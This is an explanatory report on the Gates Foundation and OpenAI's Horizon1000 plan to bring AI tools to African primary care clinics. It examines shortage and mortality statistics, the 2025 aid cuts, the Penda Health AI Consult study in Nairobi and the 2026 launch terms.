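# Horizon1000: the Gates Foundation and OpenAI partnership on AI in African primary health care

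## Staff shortages and aid cuts in African primary care before 2026

Horizon1000 is a partnership between the Gates Foundation and OpenAI that aims to bring artificial intelligence (AI) tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in several African countries by 2028. The partners announced it in January 2026 with a joint commitment of $50 million and Rwanda as the first country, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026).

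### Who treats patients where doctors are few

Primary care is the first level of health care, provided at the local clinics and health centres where people go with a fever, a pregnancy, a sick child or high blood pressure. The Gates Foundation considers it the best use of scarce health money. In the *2025 Goalkeepers Report*, the foundation's annual account of progress in global health, Gates (2025) wrote that a strong primary care system costing less than $100 per person a year can prevent up to 90% of child deaths.

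In much of sub-Saharan Africa, the person who sees the patient is not a doctor. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) puts the region at about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It cites a Global Burden of Disease study with data up to 2019 and the OECD's 2023 health report, so the numbers are a few years old. Nurses made up a third of the health workforce in the African region of the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2022, community health workers a sixth, and doctors about 7%, according to WHO's *Key findings of need-based health workforce requirements to address Africa’s disease burden* (2025).

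A community health worker is a local person with short training who gives basic care at home or in the village and refers patients to a clinic. In Kenya and some other countries, a clinical officer often handles the clinic visit. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and examine, diagnose and prescribe without a doctor present. Agweyu and colleagues write that these practitioners face complex decisions, often with no senior colleague to ask.

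Software can do a little of what that missing colleague would do. Some clinics keep patients' notes, test results and prescriptions in an electronic medical record (EMR) instead of on paper. Clinical decision support is software, often inside the EMR, that checks a health worker's diagnosis and treatment or advises on them. The health worker still makes the decision.

Older decision-support software follows rules that its designers wrote in advance. One rule might be to treat for pneumonia when a child under five has a cough and breathes faster than a set rate. The software can apply this rule only if the clinical officer enters the age, cough and breathing rate in the correct fields. If the officer instead writes "breathing fast since last night" in the notes, the software doesn't apply the rule. If the child has two illnesses at once, there may be no rule for the combination.

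In poorer countries such tools have helped staff follow clinical protocols, but Agweyu and colleagues write that rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with the way a visit runs limited their effect. They cite only a 2024 paper whose title concerns the limits of newer AI models, so it is safer to read the passage as the judgement of experienced researchers than as a measured result. That judgement seems plausible, because a clinical officer with a full waiting room has little reason to fill in a long form for advice that may not fit the patient.

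A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and comment on written notes. It can read the sentence about fast breathing as the officer typed it, weigh it against the rest of the record and adapt its advice to an unusual case. AI Consult, a tool in the EMR of a Nairobi clinic network, works this way. LLMs have different drawbacks from rule-based tools. Most of the text they learn from comes from rich countries' health systems, so Agweyu and colleagues warn that they may misjudge which diseases are common locally, how local staff write their notes and which tests or drugs a clinic has. An LLM can also produce false statements in fluent prose, which a fixed rule cannot.

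### What the shortage figures measure

OpenAI's launch statement puts the shortage of health workers in sub-Saharan Africa at approximately 5.6 million, and Bill Gates's launch text puts it at "nearly 6 million" (Gates, in *Expanding access to health care through AI*). Neither cites a source, but 5.6 million is the WHO's estimate for its African region in 2022, and Gates's figure lies between that and the 6.1 million the WHO projected for 2030. The WHO's region differs from sub-Saharan Africa in that it includes Algeria and leaves out Sudan and Somalia, but this hardly matters for figures this approximate.

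To estimate the shortage, WHO's analysts used the size and age of each country's population and the diseases people have to work out which services were needed, then converted those services into staff. They estimated that the region needed 9.75 million health workers in 2022. The workers available covered less than 43% of that need, leaving a shortage of 5.6 million. The same fact sheet counts 5.1 million health workers, which would mean a shortage of about 4.65 million, and it does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a surplus in one occupation cannot fill a gap in another. The region had 38% of the midwives it needed, 24% of the nurses and under 12% of the specialist doctors. WHO acknowledges that the analysis relies on modelled data and expert opinion, particularly about how much work one person can do.

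The shortage of 5.6 million is an estimate based on the staff that the region's illnesses would require, not a count of vacant posts. WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) put the number of trained health workers without a job at 943,000 in 2024, in a region with 46% of the staff it needs. WHO's earlier model counts licensed workers whether or not they have jobs, so the number missing from clinics is probably larger than 5.6 million.

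Ghana News Agency's *Africa’s Health Workforce growing, but shortages, migration and unemployment threaten gains* (2026) reported from the same WHO data that up to half of employed health workers in some countries are unpaid volunteers. For every ten doctors and nurses working in the region, at least one more works abroad, and 46% of health workers said they intended to leave.

Gates wrote that even the most aggressive hiring and training could not close the gap in the foreseeable future. The WHO's modelling supports him on the timescale. If countries trained 40% more people and raised the share of graduates who find posts from 70% to at least 90%, the shortage in 2030 would shrink by up to 26%. The WHO has since lowered its projection of the 2030 shortage, though only from 6.1 million to 5.85 million.

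The WHO's explanation of the shortage differs from the one in the launch texts. In 2022 the region had $20.85 billion of the $36.3 billion needed to employ the health workers in question. Halving the shortage by 2030 would cost about $120 billion, less than 2% of the region's economic output. Mohamed Yakub Janabi, the WHO's regional director for Africa, described the crisis as "no longer defined by scarcity alone, but by systemic failure". If he is right, much of the shortage comes from a lack of money for salaries. An AI tool may help a clinic's existing staff, but it does not fund jobs for qualified nurses who are out of work.

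### Deaths without care and deaths after poor care

Patients can die because they cannot reach care or because the care they receive is poor. Decision support addresses poor care, so its potential benefit depends partly on how many deaths poor care causes.

In his launch text, Gates credits the WHO with an estimate that low-quality care contributes to 6 to 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. WHO's *Quality health services* (2025) gives the range as 5.7 to 8.4 million, but the estimate comes from *Crossing the Global Quality Chasm* (2018), a report by a committee of the US National Academies. The committee commissioned analysts at Harvard, who estimated deaths from unsafe and from ineffective care only among people who had made contact with a health service. Where databases had no numbers, the analysts used published studies, and the committee stressed how little data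 many countries have.

Many of the deaths they counted fall outside primary care. They attributed 2.6 million deaths a year to unsafe care, measured by six kinds of harm, including bedsores, falls in hospital and pneumonia in patients on ventilators. Injuries were the largest item under ineffective care, accounting for another 2.1 million deaths. Advice on a clinic note would prevent few of these deaths.

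The other figure is that 60% of treatable deaths in poorer countries occur among people who had already reached care. Agweyu and colleagues use it to argue that quality is the critical problem. It comes from *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018), a study that the Gates Foundation funded but had no part in designing or analysing. The WHO also uses the figure, citing a companion report by a *Lancet Global Health* commission, *High-quality health systems in the Sustainable Development Goals era*.

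Kruk and colleagues took 61 conditions in 137 countries and asked how many people with each condition died who would have lived in a good health system. They used the average of 23 rich countries as the standard. For each condition, age group and country the calculation is

$$\text{treatable deaths} = (CF - CF_{\text{ref}}) \times \text{cases}$$

where $CF$ is the share of people with the condition who die, $CF_{\text{ref}}$ is the same share in the 23 reference countries, and the cases exclude those that public health measures could have prevented. If 5 in 100 people with some illness die in one country and 1 in 100 in the reference group, then 4 deaths in every 100 cases were treatable. Over all conditions this came to 8.6 million deaths in 2016.

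To divide these deaths, the study used surveys of how many people seek care for each condition or for a similar one. Among people who had used care, it attributed deaths above the reference rate to poor quality. These came to 5.0 million, or 58%, which later authors round up to 60%. The other 3.6 million died without using care. Nobody records death rates among people who never come to a clinic, so the study assumed one based on the countries with high fatality in the same region. Other assumptions change the totals, but poor quality still accounts for more deaths than not using care. Using four well-performing middle-income countries as the standard, for instance, lowers the numbers to 3.2 and 2.4 million.

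However, the 58% is an average over 137 countries, and sub-Saharan African countries look different. The totals for the whole region are sums of the study's four regional counts.

| Region | Deaths after poor-quality care | Deaths without use of care | Share after poor-quality care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central sub-Saharan Africa | 142,044 | 131,674 | 52% |
| Eastern sub-Saharan Africa | 349,785 | 371,610 | 48% |
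| Southern sub-Saharan Africa | 85,709 | 66,410 | 56% |
| Western sub-Saharan Africa | 354,744 | 458,243 | 44% |
| All sub-Saharan Africa | 932,282 | 1,027,937 | 48% |
| All 137 countries | 5,047,330 | 3,599,993 | 58% |

In the region where Horizon1000 is to work, slightly more treatable deaths came from people not using care than from poor care. More than 900,000 deaths a year still followed poor care, which is ample reason to work on quality. But the 60% figure is too high for this region, and the data behind it are from 2016 or earlier.

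Poor-quality care also includes more than wrong decisions. Kruk and colleagues held the health system responsible for everything that happens after a patient seeks care, including whether the patient stays in treatment. If a man starts tuberculosis drugs, drops out and dies, his death counts. By the same logic, so does the death of a woman whose clinic diagnosed her correctly but had run out of the medicine. Decision support could help prevent some of these deaths, but readers can't tell from the study how many.

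The WHO's 2026 workforce report gives more direct evidence on decisions. It found that health workers in the region correctly diagnosed about 62% of cases and gave appropriate treatment in 40% of those, so roughly one patient in four got both. An adviser inside the EMR might narrow this gap, provided that the drugs are in stock.

### The aid cuts of 2025

Many of the region's health systems depend on development assistance for health, which is health aid from richer governments and other donors. The United States had supplied around 35% of it each year for a decade, according to Think Global Health (2025). After Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025, his administration abruptly cut foreign aid and then dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), Fortune (2025) reported. Other donors also made cuts. On 25 February the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced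 a £6 billion cut in development aid, according to The Insider. According to preliminary OECD data summarised in Health Policy Watch's *Record ODA Cuts*, Germany reduced its aid by more than 17% over the year but still became the world's largest donor, because US aid fell by nearly 57%. In the same data, which cover aid of every kind, the total fell by 23.1%, the steepest one-year drop on record, and direct government aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3%.

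The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, is the usual source for figures on health aid alone. Its first estimate for 2025, made in July that year, was $39.1 billion, according to Devpolicy Blog's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). That was 21% less than in 2024, and lower American funding accounted for more than $9 billion of the drop. Health aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 25%, Euronews (2025) reported from the same study.

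By the autumn IHME had more data on cancelled USAID awards and other donors' budgets. "The cuts are bigger than we expected, not less," its lead researcher on health funding, Joseph Dieleman, said in Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo*. The newer estimate, which the Gates Foundation (2025) published in December, was that health aid fell by 26.9%. It dropped from around $49 billion in 2024 to $36 billion in 2025, according to News Ghana's *Gates Foundation Warns Child Mortality Rising as Global Health Progress Reverses* (2026). Horizon1000's $50 million is less than half of one per cent of that drop.

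Reuters (2026) cited this figure as "just under 27%" in its story on the launch and credited it to the Gates Foundation. IHME did the modelling for the foundation's Goalkeepers report. The Gates Foundation's *2025 Data Sources* (2025) explains that the estimate is based on announcements and budgets up to 17 October 2025 and assumes that when a government cuts its total aid, its health aid falls in proportion. The estimate would be inaccurate if a donor protected its health programmes or cut them first.

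Later figures from outside the foundation also indicate a decline in aid. The OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) put direct health aid from its member donors at $17.6 billion in 2024 and projected a fall of 29 to 46% by 2026, to levels last seen in 2008. The 2024 figure is smaller than IHME's $49 billion partly because it excludes governments' general contributions to international organisations. The projected fall was 53.5% for Uganda and 46.6% for the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

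The most widely repeated consequence is a projected rise in child deaths. The Goalkeepers report projected that 4.8 million children would die before the age of five in 2025, up from 4.6 million in 2024, the first increase this century. IHME had no death counts for 2025, so it based its estimate on health spending. It compared past spending with past child mortality, took the lowest mortality achieved at each level of spending as the best possible result, and assumed that each country would keep performing as well or as badly against that standard as before. Under these assumptions, a country with less to spend has more deaths. One of the researchers told NPR (2025) that direct observations will take a few years. NPR also reported that an outside expert thought the estimate sound and relatively conservative.

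People became less cautious about the number as they repeated it. In December 2025 the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that the rise in child deaths had many causes, with aid cuts a key one, according to GeekWire's *Innovation vs. aid cuts*. Reuters later wrote of the increase as something that had already happened, and by February 2026, in the Gates Foundation's *As Global Health Faces Reversal in Progress* (2026), Suzman called it "almost certain" that more children had died. The increase probably did happen, but the evidence so far is a model's output, and the organisation that commissioned the model also runs programmes justified partly by the result.

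Longer forecasts are even less certain. IHME calculated 12.5 million additional child deaths by 2045 if health aid stays 20% below its 2024 level, and 16.3 million if it stays 30% below. The estimated fall in health aid for 2025 is between 20% and 30%. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (*The Lancet Global Health*, 2026) covered all kinds of aid and people of all ages. It projected 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if current trends continue and 22.6 million under severe cuts. Because the projections vary so widely, they are better evidence that aid cuts increase deaths than of how many deaths the cuts would cause.

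The aid cuts left some health workers without pay. Josephine Barasa, a community health worker in the Kangemi area of Nairobi, described in Gates's Goalkeepers report how she lost her job by email in January 2025. She had advised young mothers on vaccination, feeding and when to go to the clinic. In February she went back to the same women unpaid, and she and her colleagues began asking churches and mosques for small donations. Health workers in Uganda and Tanzania also kept programmes going without pay, while some patients skipped or rationed their HIV medicine, Physicians for Human Rights reported in September.

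Between early December 2025 and mid-January 2026, the United States signed 15 agreements with governments in sub-Saharan Africa to restore some of its funding, tied to increases in their own health spending. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, calculated that the pledges in the earliest of these deals came to about half of what the same countries had received in 2024. Think Global Health reported that most governments had plans to fill the gap but had spent little so far. IHME expected the responses from 2026 onwards to include more private investment and new technology to stretch the remaining money.

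## The AI Consult tool in Nairobi clinics, 2024 to 2025

AI Consult is the best-documented African example of the kind of tool that Horizon1000 promises. Penda Health, a private clinic network in Nairobi, built it into its electronic medical record system, and Penda and OpenAI published a study of it in July 2025. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI supplied the language model, paid for the study and helped analyse and write up the results. The study ended nine months before Horizon1000 launched.

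### Penda Health and the first version

Penda has run clinics in Nairobi since 2012. By 2025 it had 16 clinics, which were open day and night and received nearly half a million visits a year, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). Each clinic has a laboratory and a pharmacy, and most are in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Penda was auditing its clinical officers' work and training them before it had an AI tool.

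Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, and his colleague Sarah Kiptinness used to write a separate guideline for each situation a clinician might face, such as malaria in an adult or a low platelet count. An LLM could cover far more situations than they could. In the first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, the clinician pressed a button and received a block of advice. Penda checked 100 of the model's answers from real visits and found many that helped and none that would have done harm.

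Korom told Park that clinicians used the button in only about half of visits (*AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*, 2025). Some had no time to read the text, and others felt they didn't need advice. The second reason is more serious for patient safety, because a clinician who is wrong but confident will not ask for help.

In early 2025 Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background of every visit. At first the new version showed only red pop-ups for serious problems. Testing showed that clinicians also needed to see moderate problems without being interrupted each time, so Penda added a yellow signal. It added a green signal because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was coming.

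### One visit, step by step

The tool makes five kinds of check, in the order of a visit: vital signs and main complaint, clinical note, tests, diagnosis and treatment. At each point, the EMR sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The first check covers little more than the patient's age, sex, complaint and measurements such as temperature and pulse. By the last, the model also receives the note, test results, diagnosis, prescriptions and referrals.

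The EMR sends these details without the patient's name or number, and Penda trains clinicians to keep identifiers out of their free-text notes. Penda's data team later reviewed the notes used in the study and found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000.

Along with the record, the model receives written instructions from Penda. These describe the setting (clinical officers in Nairobi), define each colour and give worked examples. They also include local knowledge that the model might lack, such as the fact that Zefcolin is a brand of cough syrup and not, as the name might suggest, a cephalosporin antibiotic. Penda also instructs the model not to mark a test as missing if only a larger hospital would do it.

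The model returns one colour, a reason and a recommended action:

- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

Clinicians can leave an entry unchanged even after a red alert. If they change it, the check runs again. Each check is a new conversation that doesn't include the model's previous advice, which may be why one clinician complained that the tool kept changing its approach to a patient's treatment.

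In one case from the study, a child of two and a half had vomited four times. The clinical officer recorded an inflamed throat and no fever, ordered a blood count and a rapid test for streptococcus, and diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis. The blood count showed haemoglobin of 9.9 grams per decilitre and unusually small red cells, both signs of anaemia, but the diagnosis did not include anaemia. AI Consult returned a red alert and advised the officer to look for a cause such as iron deficiency. The officer then added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis, so that the child could be treated for it.

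The alert was useful, though Penda's instructions already gave an unlisted anaemia as an example of an omission that deserves a red alert. It did not flag the doubtful diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis, which stayed in the record despite a negative streptococcus test.

### How the study compared clinicians

Penda introduced the tool on 30 January 2025 at its 15 clinics in Nairobi County, giving access to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. After some clinicians left the company, 57 with access and 49 without it took part. For those without access, AI Consult ran silently so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The first month was a settling-in period, and the main comparison ran from 1 March to 18 April.

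The study covered in-person visits by patients who had agreed to the use of their data. It excluded visits for which clinicians seldom write full notes, such as requests for over-the-counter medicine. The published total is 39,849 visits, but the study's table adds up to 39,579. The AI group's count seems to have been miswritten as 20,859 instead of 20,589, which does not affect the results.

To measure errors, the researchers drew 5,666 visits at random and gave the records to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians knew what a Kenyan primary care clinic can offer, but they did not know about AI Consult or which group a record came from. They scored the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment separately on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. For treatment, a 2 could mean a needlessly broad antibiotic or a small dosing mistake,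 and a 1 could mean an antibiotic for a patient with no sign of needing one.

### What 16% and 13% mean

A relative reduction compares the drop in errors with the number of errors there were to begin with. An absolute reduction is the drop itself, as a share of all visits. Physicians found a diagnostic error in about 34.5% of visits without the tool and 29.0% of visits with it, so

$$\text{absolute reduction} = 34.5\% - 29.0\% = 5.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

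$$\text{relative reduction} = \frac{5.5}{34.5} \approx 16\%$$

The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one visit in 14. The error rates in this table are approximations calculated from the published reductions.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
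|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 27.8% | 19.0% | 8.8 | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 34.9% | 31.3% | 3.6 | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 34.5% | 29.0% | 5.5 | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 56.9% | 49.6% | 7.2 | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each reduction because the physicians rated only a sample of visits, and another sample would have produced somewhat different numbers. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true reduction. For diagnosis, the data are compatible with reductions from 7% to 24%. If an interval includes zero, the data are also compatible with no effect.

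These intervals treat each visit as separate evidence, but one clinician saw about 400 of the patients in the study, so a few unusually good or poor clinicians in one group could shift the result. When the researchers allowed for this, and for differences between clinics and patients, the reductions for diagnosis and treatment hardly changed (16.8% and 12.2%), and their intervals still excluded zero. The interval for tests then included zero, so the evidence that clinicians ordered better tests is weak.

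The researchers also estimated the tool's effect at Penda over a year by multiplying the absolute reductions in error rates by 400,000 annual visits. They arrived at about 22,000 fewer visits with a diagnostic error and 29,000 fewer with a treatment error. These estimates are probably too high, because the 400,000 appears to include kinds of visit that the study left out. Penda recorded 87,931 visits of every kind during the 79 days of the study, a pace of about 406,000 a year, and a third of them were of the kinds left out. Excluding those visits lowers the estimates to roughly 15,000 and 19,000, which would still be a large effect for a network of 16 clinics.

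### What training and encouragement added

During the first month, many clinicians ignored the red alerts. Penda tracked this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last signal for any part of the record was still red. At the start, the rate was 35 to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made almost no difference. OpenAI attributes this partly to clinicians not knowing how important the alerts were. When many clinics used the tool at once, its answers also came too slowly to be useful, until Penda rewrote the code and cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late.

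From March, Penda worked to change these habits, an effort known in the study as active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others one to one. Managers asked clinicians to write notes during the visit. Each clinician with AI Consult also received a personal left-in-red rate and a ranking against colleagues, which surprised many of them. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

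Errors followed a similar pattern. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% lower and diagnostic errors 6.4% lower with the tool, but both confidence intervals included zero. In the main period, the reductions were 12.7% and 16.0%. The researchers take this as evidence for active deployment, which very likely did help. But Penda had also fixed the delays and improved the model's instructions by then, and the two periods' confidence intervals overlap, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from coaching.

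Regular feedback from managers might reduce errors by itself, and no group of clinicians received coaching and rankings without the tool. The 16% and 13% figures therefore measure the combined effect of AI Consult, coaching and rankings. A clinic that only installed the software might see results closer to those of the first month.

The researchers also think that clinicians learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red for at least one part of the record fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but did not fall in the other group. Clinicians could have reduced the red signals by practising better medicine or by learning to write notes that the tool would not flag. The decline also appeared in the first check of the treatment, before the tool had commented on it, which is some evidence for better medicine.

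The value of having fewer red alerts depends on how accurate the alerts are. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended in yellow and 21% of those that ended in green. The colours for diagnosis were therefore informative, but green was only weak reassurance. For treatment, physicians found errors in a third of the visits that ended in green. For tests, the colours were unrelated to the physicians' judgement.

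### Judging care from written notes

The physicians rated each visit from its written record, without seeing the patient, and AI Consult pushes clinicians to write fuller records. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. If two clinicians examined a child equally well, the one who wrote down more would get the better score. This effect is clearest for history and examination, where the score largely measures the note and where the study found its biggest improvement. It can also affect diagnosis scores, because the rating form let physicians mark a diagnosis as too specific for the evidence in the record.

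Better notes probably do not explain all of the reduction in errors, because a prescription is an action as well as a record. Physicians judged that clinicians had prescribed inappropriate medicines in 59% of visits without the tool and 52% with it, though that judgment depended on the symptoms the clinician wrote down. Agweyu and colleagues, including Korom and Kiptinness, say the tool reduced errors by making notes more complete. That is plausible, since a clinician has to count a patient's breaths before recording a breathing rate. The researchers did not observe any consultations, so they cannot separate better care from better records of the same care.

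The physicians also often disagreed with one another. Two of them rated each of 1,387 records, and their agreement on whether a record contained an error was only a little better than chance, at 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since the physicians did not know which group a record came from, random disagreement should be more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one. But it does make the error rates themselves doubtful. Physicians found a treatment error in 57% of ordinary visits at a company known for its attention to quality, so either care there is worse than its reputation suggests or the scoring was strict.

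UCSF CODEX, a group at the University of California, San Francisco that works on better diagnosis, warns in its *Editor's Pick* review that the unusually high starting error rates and the non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the reductions. The warning applies most to the absolute reductions. If a stricter definition of error had halved the rates in both groups, the relative reduction would be the same, but the tool would prevent half as many errors a year.

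The researchers respond to doubts about measurement mainly with a second set of ratings, for which they gave the physicians' task to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other on most parts of the record. In both models' ratings, AI Consult reduced errors, and the reductions for treatment were 21.5% and 19.1%, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. This is weak support because an OpenAI model had also advised the clinicians. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest that the larger effects may arise because clinicians had learned to write for one LLM and were then rated by another.

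Clinicians with AI Consult got the main diagnosis wrong less often than those without it (23% of visits against 27%) and left out advice to the patient less often (55% against 63%). Both groups missed a relevant additional diagnosis in 27% of visits. The child's anaemia was an additional diagnosis of this kind, so the case OpenAI chose to present the tool illustrates a benefit that the study did not find on average.

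These results come from people with an interest in the outcome. The 18 authors include Korom and Kiptinness of Penda and Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, and OpenAI selected the physicians who rated the records. The random choice of clinicians and the blind rating protect against the most obvious kinds of bias. The researchers published their analysis code but withheld the patient records for privacy. In Park's article, the academics Isaac Kohane of Harvard and Ethan Goh of Stanford praised the study, and Kohane said it was what he had been waiting for. Both had given feedback on the paper before it came out, according to OpenAI's acknowledgements. The Devex opinion piece *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* later used the two headline percentages as an example of celebrating too early.

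### Time, opinions and patients' health

AI Consult made visits longer. Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes per patient, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. The researchers say the extra time went into visits with many alerts, where clinicians also avoided more treatment errors. That seems worthwhile for the patient being seen. But when there is a queue, longer visits mean a clinician sees about a fifth fewer people in a shift, which matters in a region short of health workers.

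All 36 clinicians who answered the survey, out of 57 who had AI Consult, said it improved their care, and three quarters said the improvement was substantial. Some wanted it to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely, and one said it flagged injections as a problem even when the clinician had noted that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. In 2026 a clinical officer named Njeri told NPR that the tool had helped her catch a heart murmur in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed that the infant had a heart defect.

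The study found no clear benefit to patients' health. Penda calls patients eight days after a visit to ask how they feel. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the non-AI group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients in the two groups were also about equally likely to go to another clinic or pharmacy. The researchers say that the study was too small to detect a difference of this size, and that about 60% of patients did not answer the call.

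The findings also give a reason to distrust patients' reports as a measure of care. Patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (8% against 12%). Patients may well feel better looked after when they are given an unnecessary antibiotic than when they are advised to rest.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the group without it. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One patient in each group died. The first was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse. AI Consult was running silently and produced several red alerts recommending a closer check of the heart and lungs, but the clinician did not have access to the tool. The second was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen,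 whose clinician did have access. The tool advised giving oxygen, but this was early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the advice. The reviewers thought that correct use of AI Consult might have prevented both deaths. Two cases are far too few to show that the tool saves lives, and the researchers called for larger studies designed to measure patients' health. Penda was already running one, a randomised trial of AI Consult 2.0 with the global health organisation PATH.

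## The launch in January 2026: what was promised, and why Rwanda came first

OpenAI announced Horizon1000 on 20 January 2026, nine months after the Penda study ended. Bill Gates presented it the next day in Davos, Switzerland, at the World Economic Forum, a yearly meeting of political and business leaders. Both partners published short statements that gave a sum, a number of clinics and a date, but few details of how the money would be used to produce working tools.

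### The terms

OpenAI and Gates both described the commitment as $50 million in "funding, technology, and technical support", with the goal of reaching 1,000 primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028. On this wording, the $50 million includes the value of technology and technical support as well as cash. Some of it presumably covers the use of OpenAI's models, and some the work of installing and adapting them. The support is for African leaders, who are to decide how to use it.

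OpenAI called the project a pilot and its target an "ambitious goal". A pilot is normally a small trial to help decide whether to expand, but 1,000 clinics would be more than 60 times the 15 in the Penda study.

Neither partner defined what it means to reach a clinic. If a clinic counts as soon as the software runs there, the partners could meet their goal with little effect on care. At Penda, many clinicians ignored the tool's red alerts at first. Reaching 1,000 clinics would be much harder if a clinic counted only when staff used the tool in most visits.

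Jerving (2026), in *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*, and GeekWire (2026) both gave the amount as "up to $50 million", while the partners' own statements give $50 million without the qualification. Under the "up to" wording, the partners could spend $30 million and still keep their word. Gates called the sum "just the beginning" in Davos, which suggests that he expected to spend more. Still, it is safer to treat $50 million as the planned total than as a guaranteed one.

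The period is also unclear. The Associated Press (AP) report *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* gives the funding period as two years, while Gates wrote only of "the next few years". "By 2028" could mean by the start of that year, which fits the AP report, or by the end, which gives the partners almost three years. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) gives four years, which fits neither reading. Starting from nothing, the partners would have to add about 43 clinics a month to finish by the start of 2028, or about 29 a month to finish by the end.

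Rwanda was to test the technology first, in more than 50 clinics, AP reported after speaking to Andrew Muhire, a senior health ministry official. Gates said in Davos that Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria would follow (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*). The written statements name only Rwanda, and nobody gave dates or clinic numbers for the other three countries. If Rwanda stayed at about 50 clinics, the other three would need an average of more than 300 each to bring the total to 1,000.

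### What the tools are supposed to do

According to OpenAI's statement, AI can help health workers navigate complex guidelines and reduce their administrative work so that they have more time for patients. GeekWire, drawing on the partners' announcement, gives a longer list of uses: recording patients' details on arrival, triage (deciding who needs care first), referrals, follow-up, and medical information in local languages.

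Gates described a visit in more detail at Davos, Jerving reported. A patient would first talk to an AI application at home, for free and in her own language. When she came to the clinic, the clinician would receive a summary of that conversation, so the patient wouldn't have to repeat herself. The software would transcribe the consultation, and afterwards she could ask the application follow-up questions. It would also tell patients which services are available and when to come for appointments.

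He called this a "horizontal" use of AI, because the same system would serve patients with any complaint. A "vertical" tool does one medical job, such as reading a pregnancy ultrasound to show whether a woman needs referral for a complicated delivery. But Gates told Reuters that Horizon1000 would probably focus at first on pregnant women and people with HIV, who would receive advice before they reached the clinic (*Gates and OpenAI team up for AI health push in African countries*, 2026). He thought this early advice would help most when patient and health worker speak different languages.

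The proposed uses are much broader than that of AI Consult, which checks a clinician's record and does not interact with patients. The Penda results are therefore relevant to only one of them, advice to health workers. They do not show how well an AI application would advise a pregnant woman at home, where no clinical officer is present to notice a mistake.

The partners promised that the tools would support health workers, not replace them, and Muhire told AP that the technology should strengthen clinical judgement. In a region so short of staff, few people are likely to lose a clinic job to software. But the promise doesn't cover what AI should do where there is no health worker to support. Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, said in the same Davos session that the fund and Chad's government use AI to read tuberculosis scans in camps for Sudanese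 refugees. Nobody lost work, he said, because the camps had no radiologists. The software there does a radiologist's job, and an application that advises patients at home would also do part of a nurse's job.

### The aim of doubling efficiency

Gates's most specific claim was about speed. He told the Davos session that the goal was care of much higher quality and, "if possible, twice as efficient as it is today". He went further with Reuters, saying that a typical visit could be about twice as fast and much better. Neither account of his remarks includes a study to support the claim.

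In Nairobi, however, AI Consult lengthened the median visit from 13.0 to 16.4 minutes. It added checks without removing any paperwork, whereas Gates was describing software that writes the notes and summarises the patient's history, so the result doesn't refute him. But it does suggest that the two parts of his goal, faster visits and better care, are in tension, because advice that improves care takes time to read and act on.

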